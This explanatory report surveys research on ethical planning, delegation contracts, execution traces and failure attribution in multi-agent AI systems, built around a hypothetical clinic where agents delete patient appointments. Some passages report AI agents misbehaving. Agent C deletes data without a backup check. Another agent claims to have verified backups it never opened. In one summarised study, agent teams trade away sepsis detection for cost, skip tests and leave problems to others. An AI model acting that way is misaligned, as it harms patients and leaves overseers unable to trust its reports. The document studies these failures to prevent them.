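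Grandi and colleagues sort values into levels of priority. To compare two plans, a program starts at the top level and stops at the first one where the plans satisfy different values. If one plan satisfies every value the other does at that level, and at least one more, it is better, regardless of the lower levels. (In another version, the program counts the satisfied values at each level.) Many trivial values therefore can't outweigh a serious one, as they could if the program gave each value a score and added up the scores.

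The agent's goals go into the same ranking, and a setting called the degree of morality determines how high. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which is annoying. Its values, in order of priority, are never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anyone. If its goals rank below both values, the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the hospital can rank arriving without delay above not annoying people, so the robot uses the horn. Near an operating theatre the horn counts as dangerous, so the robot asks even if the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues recommend limiting the setting so that goals never rank above safety.

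Suppose the clinic could reach its savings target only by deleting the appointments. Whoever ranked saving money against keeping the appointments then decided the outcome, because the best plan is to delete them if saving money ranks higher and to leave everything alone if keeping them does.

Comparing two given plans takes little computing time, but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A system may therefore be able to rank the plans it has found but not show that the top-ranked plan is the best possible. The method is also less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to a degree, because if the target is a 30 per cent saving, it treats a plan that saves 29 per cent the same as one that saves nothing.

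### Working out responsibility in advance

The tests so far treat the plan as the work of one agent, but in the clinic the result of C's deletion depends on A, B and the administrator. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, let an agent choose its plan by working out what it might become responsible for, given what the others may do. They define two main kinds of causal responsibility:

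- An agent is *actively responsible* for an outcome if its actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the other agents did, and the outcome was not inevitable from the start.
- An agent is *passively responsible* for an outcome if it occurred and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while all the others acted as they did.

In one example, two cars reach a junction, both drive on, and they collide. Both drivers are passively responsible for the crash because either could have prevented it by waiting, but neither is actively responsible because the other could have waited. A driver who never moves is actively responsible for failing to cross.

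C is not actively responsible for the clinic's loss, because it would have left the database alone if A had given it a correct list. C is passively responsible, as is each of the others whose act or omission was a cause of the loss.

Sometimes neither definition applies to anyone. If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, no single man guaranteed the result or could have prevented it. Parker and colleagues therefore add contributive responsibility. An agent has it if they belong to a group whose actions together guaranteed the outcome, and the other members' actions would not have guaranteed it without theirs. They prove that for every avoidable outcome, at least one agent is responsible in this sense. The proof concerns only causal responsibility, and they do not try to define moral responsibility.

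Before acting, an agent doesn't know what the others will do. It *anticipates* responsibility under a plan if at least one possible course of events would make it responsible. C anticipates passive responsibility for losing the appointments if it plans to delete the whole list without checking it, because the list may be wrong. Parker and colleagues prove that a group with a shared goal will reach it, unless that is impossible, if every agent chooses a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for missing the goal. This holds even if the agents cannot communicate.

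However, such plans may not exist. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines a standard that an agent can always meet. It replaces fixed plans with strategies, in which each action depends on what has happened so far. For example, an agent following a strategy might delete the list only if B has reported a backup, instead of always deleting it at step six.

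In their example, a robot looks after a plant that should get water exactly once a day, from either the robot or the rain. The robot waters it in the morning, and in the evening it rains. The robot is passively responsible for the second watering, since doing nothing would have worked that day. But it has an excuse, because doing nothing would have failed on a dry day. Passive responsibility is *inexcusable* if another strategy would have prevented the outcome and was at least as good at preventing it in every situation that could have arisen. C has no excuse for deleting the list without a report from B, because waiting would never have put the data at greater risk and in this case would have saved the appointments.

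Checking whether a fixed plan could make an agent passively responsible is NP-complete. Checking for inexcusable responsibility under strategies can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the problem description, so large problems may be impractical to check.

The definitions also leave out probability. C anticipates responsibility for a one-in-a-billion mistake by A just as for a likely one, and Parker and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonably likely" would be a more intuitive threshold. In the version with strategies, the result also depends on what the modeller assumes about the environment. If the modeller assumed that A never marks the wrong data, C would anticipate no responsibility for losing the appointments.

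### Asking why one plan is worse

A person can do little with a bare verdict of "impermissible." In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) propose answering questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" They imagine a care robot that can persuade an elderly man to exercise either by begging him or by falsely telling him that its owners will scrap it if he becomes unhealthy. If the robot plans to lie, a supervisor can suggest begging instead. The system then makes a second plan with that change and explains that only the second plan is permissible, because lying is bad and begging is not.

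The 2022 paper by Krarup and colleagues sets out the full procedure. If the clinic's administrator asked "Why archive the scans rather than delete the appointments?" and chose the do-no-harm principle, the system would do the following:

1. Turn the question into a constraint, that the plan must delete the appointments.
2. Look for a plan that meets both this constraint and the principle.
3. If there is none, drop the principle and plan again with the constraint alone.
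4. Work out why each of the two plans passes or fails.
5. Report the difference. Archiving is permissible because it causes no loss, and deleting is impermissible because it causes the loss of the appointments.

The system can also identify every change a plan needs to pass. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to make it fail the deontological test, so someone would have to remove both.

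Krarup and colleagues tested such explanations on 300 people online and analysed 245 people's answers, excluding those who finished implausibly fast or slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the trolley problem with an explanation based on one of the three principles, then predicted the robot's judgment of the footbridge case. Predictions differed significantly depending on the principle, so participants had learned something about how the robot judges. Explanations that also covered the alternative action seemed to work slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every group received some explanation, so the study can't show how people would have done without one. The choices were also between two single actions, which are much easier to follow than a plan with dozens of steps.

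### Letting a language model draft the rules

All these methods need someone to write rules or numbers for each new problem. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) built a prototype in which a language model drafts the rules. The user uploads a planning problem in PDDL, the standard language for planners, and names general principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good). The language model proposes specific rules with a reason for each. The user edits them and rates the importance of the ethical features in each rule from 1 to 5. The model then translates the rules into code, which the user checks. An ordinary planner makes a plan with the rules, and the system shows it beside a plan made without them.

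The prototype comes with example problems about self-driving cars, elderly care, and firefighting. Zhong and colleagues report no tests with users. They cite an earlier evaluation of the underlying method with a version of DeepSeek-R1, in which the generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning and 82.2 per cent of code generation attempts succeeded. They call these results promising but not exceptional. Current models would probably do better, but a high success rate for code would not show that the rules were the right ones.

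The reviewer must make that judgment, which requires understanding both the situation and PDDL. Zhong and colleagues admit that their intended experts are unlikely to know the language. The clinic's administrator could not check the code, and Planwright's engineers could not judge the rules. The planner also receives the rules as costs on actions, so a planner that minimises cost can still break a rule if every alternative costs more.

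### Who answers for the labels

If a harmful plan passes a check, an investigator will want to know who wrote the labels. Lindner and colleagues do not require the labels to be consistent with each other. They let a modeller mark every loss of data as bad and every deletion as neutral, and leave the modeller to decide whether that makes sense. A check therefore moves part of the responsibility for the plan to the person who wrote the labels, or to the company that supplied them.

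No check can find a harm that the model leaves out. If the clinic's model had no fact for the appointments, deleting them would pass all three tests, for the same reason that a planner overlooks such side effects. The orchestrator in the clinic case may have no action model at all, so somebody might have to write one before running any of these tests.

The choice of moral principle can also change the outcome. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) ran the same HTN planner with five sets of moral rules on 1,000 simulated rescues, applying the rules during execution. Each agent had orders to save one particular victim and might come across others on the way. In the runs where crossing dangerous ground took no extra time, the agent that only followed orders always saved the assigned victim. An agent that avoided dangerous ground saved that victim in 81 per cent of those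 runs, and one that made detours whenever they raised a utility score did so in 63 per cent.

Combining those two rules lowered the figure to 51 per cent. Adding a third rule, that no detour may endanger the assigned rescue, brought it back to 81 per cent. The agent with three rules also rescued more people on average than the one with two (1.54 against 1.36). The researchers chose the utility score, counting a victim on board as half a victim delivered to safety. The rules are about victims and hazards, so a clinic would need new ones.

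A person who can choose the ethical principle used to check a plan can also choose the verdict. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, a railway worker dislikes the do-no-harm answer to the trolley problem, asks again under utilitarianism, and carries out the plan that utilitarianism permits. They present this as a way to explore a plan's ethics. After an accident, it would look as if the worker had switched principles to get permission, unless the organisation had fixed the principle beforehand or at least recorded every question.

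Defenders of written rules can reply that people can inspect and contest them. Grandi and colleagues note that when their method ranks one plan above another, a particular value or set of values always decides the comparison. A patient's lawyer could ask why saving money ranked above keeping the appointments, and somebody at the clinic or at Planwright would have set that order. The lawyer would have no written ranking to challenge if the orchestrator had no written values.

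This reply is good when a label is wrong but weaker when the label is missing, because a reader has to notice the gap, and the people most likely to notice it rarely see the file. If the clinic's receptionists were given a plain list of everything the system counts as a loss, they could see that the appointments were not on it, even without understanding planning.

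## Handing out subtasks so that someone answers for each

A delegator can hand over the work of a subtask, the authority to do it, or accountability for the result without handing over the other two. Companies often keep track of these with a RACI matrix, a table showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Cranefield and Oren explain in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) that several people can share the work, but only one is accountable, and that person has "yes or no authority" over the activity.

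The clinic's orchestrator assigned work and authority but no accountability. B had to check the backups but could not stop C, which could delete live data without having to find out whether B had finished. The administrator could say yes or no, but the list did not show that B had skipped its check.

### A contract for each handoff

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for delegation among AI agents and people that begins with how to split a task. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the subtask until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test.

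"Check that backups exist" fails this rule because a backup file can exist and be empty. A better subtask would be to restore the latest backup of each listed store to a test server and report how many records it contains. The orchestrator could then compare that number with the record count in the live store.

The next step is choosing who does the work. Tomašev and colleagues imagine online markets where agents and people bid for subtasks and prove their skills with digital certificates. The winning bidder gets a contract that states the required result, how the delegator will verify it, and the penalty for failure. The contract also protects the bidder, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels. The two sides agree in advance how often the bidder will report progress, and whether it must follow a strict specification or may split the task again. The clinic could have used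 such contracts, though it didn't need a market because Planwright and Storesift had already supplied the agents.

In areas such as healthcare, Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to receive access only when it needs it, only for the length of the task, and where appropriate only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the access that part requires. This is difficult with common tools such as MCP, a popular standard for connecting AI models to data and software, which gives an agent either full use of a tool or none and has no built-in way to allow reading but not deleting. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding access tokens that every delegator in a chain can restrict further.

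The delegator monitors the work while it is under way. Checking only the final result takes little effort, but for long or critical tasks they recommend following the intermediate steps too. A delegator often can't observe a subcontractor's subcontractor, because the two have no contract with each other and may use different software. In that case, each agent monitors the one it hired and sends a signed report up the chain, and the agent at the top checks how well the others are monitoring.

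When the work is done, the delegator verifies it. It can inspect the result, hire an outside auditor, ask for a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or have several agents check the work independently and reward those who agree with the majority. Payment stays in escrow until the work is verified. Current practice is much looser. Under A2A, a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks, a delegator accepts a task once the other agent marks it complete.

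The table shows what the clinic's handoffs could have stated under these rules.

| Handoff | Result, and how to verify it | Authority |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Administrator to orchestrator | A plan that cuts costs by 30 per cent; staff work for a week with the listed stores disconnected | Propose changes and disconnect stores, but delete nothing |
| Orchestrator to A | A list of unused stores, with the date anyone last opened each; the orchestrator compares the dates with the access records | Read only |
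| Orchestrator to B | A restored copy of each listed store; the orchestrator compares its record count with the original | Read the stores and backups, and write to a test server |
| Orchestrator to C | The approved stores are gone and all others remain; the orchestrator compares the storage before and after | Delete only stores that have both a result from B and the administrator's approval, for one hour |

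With these terms, B's silence would have blocked the deletion, because C would never have received permission.

If the data had disappeared anyway, the contracts would determine who was accountable. Tomašev and colleagues hold that whoever accepts a task answers for all of it, including the parts passed on to others, and cannot shift the blame to a subcontractor. The clinic would therefore turn to the party behind the orchestrator. If that is Planwright, it would bear final responsibility for the skipped check, since it also supplies B. Planwright would also answer to the clinic for the wrong mark, and then seek recourse from Storesift.

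For long chains, they add "liability firebreaks," set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for renewed authority. The clinic's orchestrator should have faced this choice before the deletion.

None of this works unless a person or company answers for the orchestrator. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, argue for treating agents as tools bound to a person or organisation that answers for them, but the system they built binds an agent to its user. Here the user is the clinic, which would then have a claim against itself. Tomašev and colleagues set no rule for the orchestrator's developer, so their chain of accountability includes Planwright only if a contract adds it.

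Tomašev and colleagues also offer no tests of the framework. They expect verification to take a lot of time and computing power, so they would let agents skip most of it for short, low-risk tasks. In a competitive market, agents may skip it for risky tasks too, to be faster or cheaper than their rivals. They therefore recommend compulsory checks for certain kinds of work, including handling health data.

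### A duty to report failure

A penalty does little good if an agent did its best and failed. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, give the example of an agent that can't deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. The organisation needs to get this information to someone who can act on it.

They define an accountability agreement AA(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*) between two agents. Once condition *r* holds, *y* has the right to ask *x* for an account of the process *u*, and *x* must give one. They also require that *x* be able to do so. An agent can answer for a process only if it has control over it and knows what is happening in it, if necessary through accounts that other agents owe it. The clinic would have needed at least these two agreements:

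- AA(orchestrator, administrator, always, the whole clean-up)
- AA(B, orchestrator, A has finished its list, the backup check)

With similar agreements for A and C, the administrator could ask the orchestrator about any step, and the orchestrator could get the answer from the agent that carried it out. Baldoni and colleagues prove that agreements built this way connect every step to the agent at the top.

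The account itself is a sequence of events, which a program can compare with the intended order. If a dot means "before", the clinic's process is

mark · check · approve · delete.

After each event, the program works out what still has to happen. Once A has marked the stores, check · approve · delete remains. If the approval comes next, the check can no longer come before it, so the remainder becomes 0, which means the process has failed. The account "mark, approve" shows what went wrong and is available before C deletes anything. The designer can attach a recovery step to this account, such as withdrawing the approval and sending the list back to B. Baldoni and colleagues prove that the account will be available to the agent in charge of recovery.

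In *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo*, the same group added these ideas to JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents. An agent that takes on a role commits to all the role's goals, which can include reporting a failure or dealing with one. In their example, robots make metal plates, and a motor in a rotating table breaks down. One agent's goal is to report the broken motor's number, and another's is to schedule the repair.

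A duty to report a failed subtask exists only if the designer writes it in, and the designer can give it to an agent other than the one assigned the subtask. At the clinic, a separate agent could watch for a missing result from B. This would suit the clinic because an agent that skips a check may also fail to report skipping it.

The proofs have practical limits. They show that an agent will be able to give an account, but not that the account will be honest, and agents in these systems can choose to violate their obligations. Recovery also works only for failures the designer anticipated. If Planwright never considered that B might skip its check, it would not have written a recovery step.

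Cranefield and Oren also object that a single report of events is not enough. Accountability among people usually has three phases, in which one party gives information, the other questions it, and then the questioner reaches a judgment. In their invented earthquake scenario, a delivery robot arrives hours late because of an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot replies that its rules allow this only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the limit to one hour.

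A report that an obstacle had caused the delay would have left the bad rule in place. Likewise, Planwright would know from "B returned no result" that something had failed, but its engineers would still have to find out whether B lacked access to the backups, misread its instructions, or could mark its task complete without doing it.

### Answering for what one accepts

Tomašev and colleagues trace accountability through contracts, and Baldoni and colleagues trace it through duties to report. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assigns it according to what each agent accepted. The argument draws on Promise Theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate, in which an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. For example, a person who throws a ball can't promise that someone else will catch it, because that choice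 belongs to the catcher, who is "downstream" of the throw. Under the Downstream Principle, whoever receives an offer, an instruction or a piece of data is responsible for accepting it and acting on it.

Burgess applies this to each part of an AI agent. The language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, since it could refuse. The program around the model is responsible for acting on the response, however inappropriate. If a tool returns false results, the program is responsible for rejecting them. A tool's access settings are responsible for letting the program in. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the chain.

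In the clinic, the orchestrator accepted A's list and went on without a result from B. The administrator accepted the list from the orchestrator, C accepted the approved list, and the storage service accepted C's command. Any of them could have prevented the loss by refusing. The principle identifies each of these points, which makes it a good way to find missing safeguards.

The principle is less convincing as a way to decide who should answer for the loss. Accepting something means little without a way to check it, and the administrator could not tell from the list that the appointments had no backup. The principle also moves responsibility away from whoever made the original mistake. Burgess notes that a tool's terms and conditions usually make the user responsible for using it safely, apart from serious bugs, and that users often agree to them "with only half a thought".

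Unlike Porter and colleagues, Burgess would also hold AI agents responsible when tracing a decision to a person is impractical. Naming C as responsible would not help the patients, because C cannot compensate them.

The three approaches treat the orchestrator's developer differently. Under Tomašev and colleagues' contracts, Planwright answers for everything the orchestrator delegates if Planwright sold the clean-up as a service, but possibly for nothing if the clinic licensed the software and ran it. In Baldoni and colleagues' organisations, the designer decides who must report to whom but doesn't have to answer to anyone. If Planwright forgot to give any agent the duty to report a missing check, Planwright would have made the most important mistake, but no agent would have broken a rule. Burgess judges the developer by whether it promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise. The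 user may bear any risk beyond that.

Planwright should answer for the skipped check under any sensible version of these rules, because it built B and designed the sequence that let C start without B's result. The clinic could have refused to buy the product, but it probably could not have changed that sequence. Burgess's approach leads to the same result if Planwright advertised a backup check. If Planwright's terms made the customer bear the risk of all deletions, the clinic would be responsible instead, although Planwright would still have been the company best able to prevent the loss.

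### Whether naming one agent changes what a team does

These proposals assume that agents behave better when each one has a clear duty. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The researchers compared an agent working alone with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message each other. Most combinations of model and team design were run about 30 times.

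One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost at least $108,000, which is over the $100,000 limit. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

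With three of the models, teams sacrificed safety much more than single agents did. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. The gap was about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

The other programming job was to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

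To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Some agents argued that the problem was acceptable or left it to another agent. Together, testing, noticing and trying to fix statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the performance gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

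The team then tried several remedies. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before splitting the task and shared it with every coder. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
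| :- | :- | :- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable approach. A lead alone worked well on the sepsis task, but its effect on the news task was close to zero and not statistically significant. The specification seems to help in a different way. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that on the sepsis task it made each coder more cautious within its own part, since it did not make agents test more or notice more problems.

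Some arrangements that sound similar to a safety lead did not close the gap on the sepsis task. In one, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and was told to fix any problem, whichever part it came from. Those coders could change the same files as a safety lead, so the power to act was not enough when everyone had it. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

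The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or getting around sanctions. They gave some teams an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside the normal chain of delegation. Teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent when both used Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on this task.

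This is good evidence that the clinic's orchestrator should have made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole clean-up. In both the clean-up and the sepsis task, saving money conflicted with protecting patients, and each agent looked only at its own part. But the experiments covered only Claude models, and the safety score measures priorities more than skill, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at great expense. A safety lead at the clinic might likewise protect the appointments by refusing every deletion, so the clinic would still have to decide how much to spend on caution.

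Naming a safety lead also does not settle who is accountable to the patients, because the lead in these experiments faced no consequences if it failed.

### Accountable in name only

Giving that role to a person creates another problem, because the person may not have time to check everything. Suppose the clinic names the administrator as accountable for all deletions, and the orchestrator sends a list of 2,000 items. At ten seconds each, reading the list would take more than five and a half hours. The administrator would probably skim and approve it, so the clinic would have someone to blame but would be no better protected against mistaken deletions.

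Tomašev and colleagues warn against including people in a chain merely to absorb liability, and against sending them so many requests that they start to approve everything. They recommend letting low-risk steps run without interruption and requiring a written justification for risky or uncertain ones. The administrator might then have to decide only whether to delete a database that staff opened this morning and that has no backup. Tomašev and colleagues leave open how many agents one person can reliably oversee.

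The definition used by Baldoni and colleagues also supports the objection. By that definition, being held to account for a process requires control over it and awareness of what is happening in it, so the administrator could not properly account for the deletion, whatever the job description said. The sepsis experiment provides some support too. In one arrangement, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do but had no tools for editing files. This arrangement did not close the gap, but a safety lead who could edit files closed it with most of the models. The comparison is only suggestive, because the manager also depended on the coders to notice and report problems.

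Letting people set conditions before they accept can help prevent empty appointments. Cranefield and Oren describe an earlier protocol by Baldoni's group in which agents can state what resources they need before accepting a goal, and answer only for goals they have explicitly accepted. An agent that asks for too little is accountable for having declared an impossible goal possible. At the clinic, the administrator could ask for the date each store was last opened, the result of B's check, and enough time to read them. If the clinic refused, there would be a record that the clinic had known what the job required.

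The protocol suits software better than employees. The administrator might not know that B existed, and so would not know to ask for its results. Employees also often can't refuse a duty their employer assigns. It would therefore be unfair to hold the administrator to a bad bargain, so the clinic and Planwright should provide the essentials without being asked. At a minimum, the person who answers for deletions needs to see B's result before C starts and be able to withdraw C's permission.

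## Keeping a record and tracing the harm to a step

Once the appointments are gone, the clinic needs an execution trace to find out how it happened. This is a record of which agent did what, in what order, on what instructions and with what result. Somebody has to decide what the trace will contain before anything goes wrong, because much of this information cannot be recovered afterwards.

### What to record at each handoff

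A useful trace has an entry for every handoff. The entry for the clinic's last handoff, in which C received the approved list, might contain the following.

| What to record | Entry for C's deletion |
| :- | :- |
| Who acted | C, its version, and the model it ran on |
| Instructions | The orchestrator's brief to C, word for word |
| Inputs | The approved list and everything else C had in front of it, which did not include a result from B |
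| Outputs | C's messages, its commands to the storage service, and the service's replies |
| Authority | The administrator's approval, what the administrator saw when giving it, and the permission that let C delete data |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs by AI agents, records most of this, along with each system's code and configuration. Its format is designed for debugging, so it has no separate field for authority. The clinic would need one to find out who allowed the deletion.

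Inputs are easy to leave out of the trace. With only outputs, it would show that C deleted the database, but not whether C ignored a warning or never received one.

Software companies are working on a shared format for recording what agents do. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software, defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it took part in, the model it used, and any error. Recording the instructions and messages is optional. A company may have good reason to leave them out, since a clinic's messages can contain patients' data, but the trace then won't show what each agent knew. The fields listed above identify the software but not the person whose authority it used. The conventions were still in development in May 2026, according to the database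 company Greptime (2026).

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It covers industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reported at the time that guidelines would follow in the coming months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, another NIST centre has released a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions, and NIST planned to ask health care organisations and others about their problems with agents.

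Lin and colleagues built a system that binds an agent to its user and offers stronger proof of authority than an ordinary cryptographic key. A key proves only that someone holds it, not that it hasn't been copied by a thief or that the agent's program hasn't been replaced. In their system, the agent checks its user's biometric data before it will work, and an entry on a public blockchain links the agent to that user and to a digital fingerprint of its program. When the agent deals with another party, it supplies a cryptographic proof that the program now running matches the fingerprint, and a signed credential stating what the user has permitted. The other party can check both without seeing the program.

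At the clinic, such a system could prove that it was really C that deleted the database, and that C had the administrator's permission, but it could not show why B skipped its check.

### Why logged actions are better evidence than stated reasons

An investigator could also ask the agents why they acted, or read the reasoning they wrote during the run. This can suggest where to look, but it is weaker evidence than a log of actions, because a language model can write that it checked a backup without opening one, while a storage service normally logs a command only when it receives one. If B had written "all backups verified" but the service had no record of anyone opening a backup, the clinic should rely on the service's log.

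In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that the transcript of a run can be a poor guide to what happened. They studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, where the final state of the database determines whether a run succeeded. About 90 per cent of the 660 runs in their main test failed, but many of the failures ended without an error and with a fluent, polite reply. When they had a language model, Mistral-24B, judge the runs from the transcripts, it labelled 99 per cent of them failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating failures from successes. Mistral-24B is fairly small, so a stronger model might do better.

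Models that trace failures depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 runs of an agent in a text-based game. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error in each run, and the models found the faulty step in 56 to 59 per cent of them. When Xu and Gao deleted the agent's reasoning, accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. A tracing model could therefore identify the wrong step if an agent's reasoning does not match its actions.

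### The decisive error

With a trace, an investigator can look for the step that caused the harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally defined such a step in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and many later studies use their definition.

Let τ be a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a step *i* at which an agent made a mistake. Keep everything before it, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the run continue from there. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ⁾. If Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0, the correction turns failure into success, and the mistake at step *i* is decisive. Several steps may qualify, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

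*i*\* = min { *i* : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

The agent that acted at step *i*\* is the one responsible for the failure, in their terminology.

To apply this to the clinic, someone first has to decide what counts as failure. The administrator asked for a 30 per cent saving and got it, so by that standard the run succeeded and contains no decisive error. Suppose instead that the run fails if the appointments are lost. Four steps might then qualify:

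- *Step 2, the orchestrator's split.* If the orchestrator had made C wait for B's result, C would never have started.
- *Step 3, A's marking.* A correct mark would have kept the database off the list.
- *Step 4, B's omission.* A proper check would have found that there was no backup. This would have saved the appointments if anyone had acted on the result.
- *Step 6, C's deletion.* C could have refused to delete a store that had no backup.

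The administrator's request and approval are not on the list because the definition considers only agents.

The orchestrator's split is the earliest candidate for the decisive error, but it qualifies only if it was a mistake. If the investigator judges the split risky but acceptable, the decisive error is A's wrong mark. That judgment about good design therefore determines whether the search ends at Planwright's orchestrator or Storesift's subagent.

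Other researchers define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues consider each agent's assigned job. If one agent makes an error and a second agent responsible for catching it misses it, they attribute the failure to the second agent's step, because the system could still recover until then. Naagarajan and Streif look for the first change to the database after which the correct final state can no longer be reached.

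| Definition | Decisive step at the clinic | Company that supplied the agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Zhang and colleagues: the earliest mistake whose correction would bring success | The orchestrator's split, or A's wrong mark if the split was acceptable | Planwright or Storesift |
| Chen and colleagues: the step at which an agent misses an error it had the job of catching | B's skipped check | Planwright |
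| Naagarajan and Streif: the first change that puts the right result out of reach | C's deletion | Planwright |

Each definition makes sense for repairing software. In a dispute over the clinic's loss, Storesift's lawyers would probably cite Chen and colleagues, and Planwright's would cite Zhang and colleagues and defend the orchestrator's split. A court or an auditor would have to choose a definition before the trace could help.

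### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs for testing how well programs find decisive errors. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five specialised agents, and 126 come from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each task. The tasks are questions that require work such as searching the web or reading files, and every log ends without a correct answer.

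Three experts on AI agents each labelled a third of the logs, recording which agent was mainly at fault, at which step, and why. Each was initially unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and the three discussed these until all were convinced. They then checked each other's work. The whole process took about 84 hours, almost half an hour per log. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when several agents make mistakes, deciding which mistake is the most serious can be subjective.

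Language models did poorly at the same task in 2025. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in 14.2 per cent.

### Following an error through the run

A method called EMFA did considerably better in October 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. A long log may contain many faulty steps, most of which only pass on an earlier error, so EMFA tries to reconstruct how the error spread. Applied to the clinic, a simplified version works like this:

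1. Find the step at which the failure became visible. This is C's deletion.
2. Divide the log into subtasks, and record which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. Follow these links backwards from the visible failure. C worked from the approved list, which came from the orchestrator, which had it from A.
4. Go through the same steps again in the order they happened. At each one, a language model notes whether an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. A's wrong mark enters at step 3 and reaches C unchanged.
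5. Choose a few candidates, and have a language model assess whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

B is hard to find in this way because it returned nothing that a later step could use. EMFA also uses simple rules to find required actions that an agent left out. It searches separately for loops, in which agents keep trying to solve the same problem without progress. With the loop search, EMFA found the right step in 50.0 per cent of the logs from CaptainAgent's teams, compared with 33.3 per cent without it.

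When several corrections would have worked, EMFA uses rules that divide responsibility between agents. One of these rules separates the agent that wrote a plan from the agent that executes it. The agent that gave an instruction is at fault if the instruction was wrong or ambiguous, while the agent that received it is at fault if it did not follow a sound instruction. Under this rule, C would probably not be the decisive agent, since it deleted exactly what its instructions listed. B would be at fault for skipping a check that its brief clearly required, and the orchestrator would be at fault for a plan that let C start anyway.

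The table compares EMFA with random choice, a single model that reads the whole log at once, and CHIEF, an earlier method that, like EMFA, maps how steps depend on each other. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

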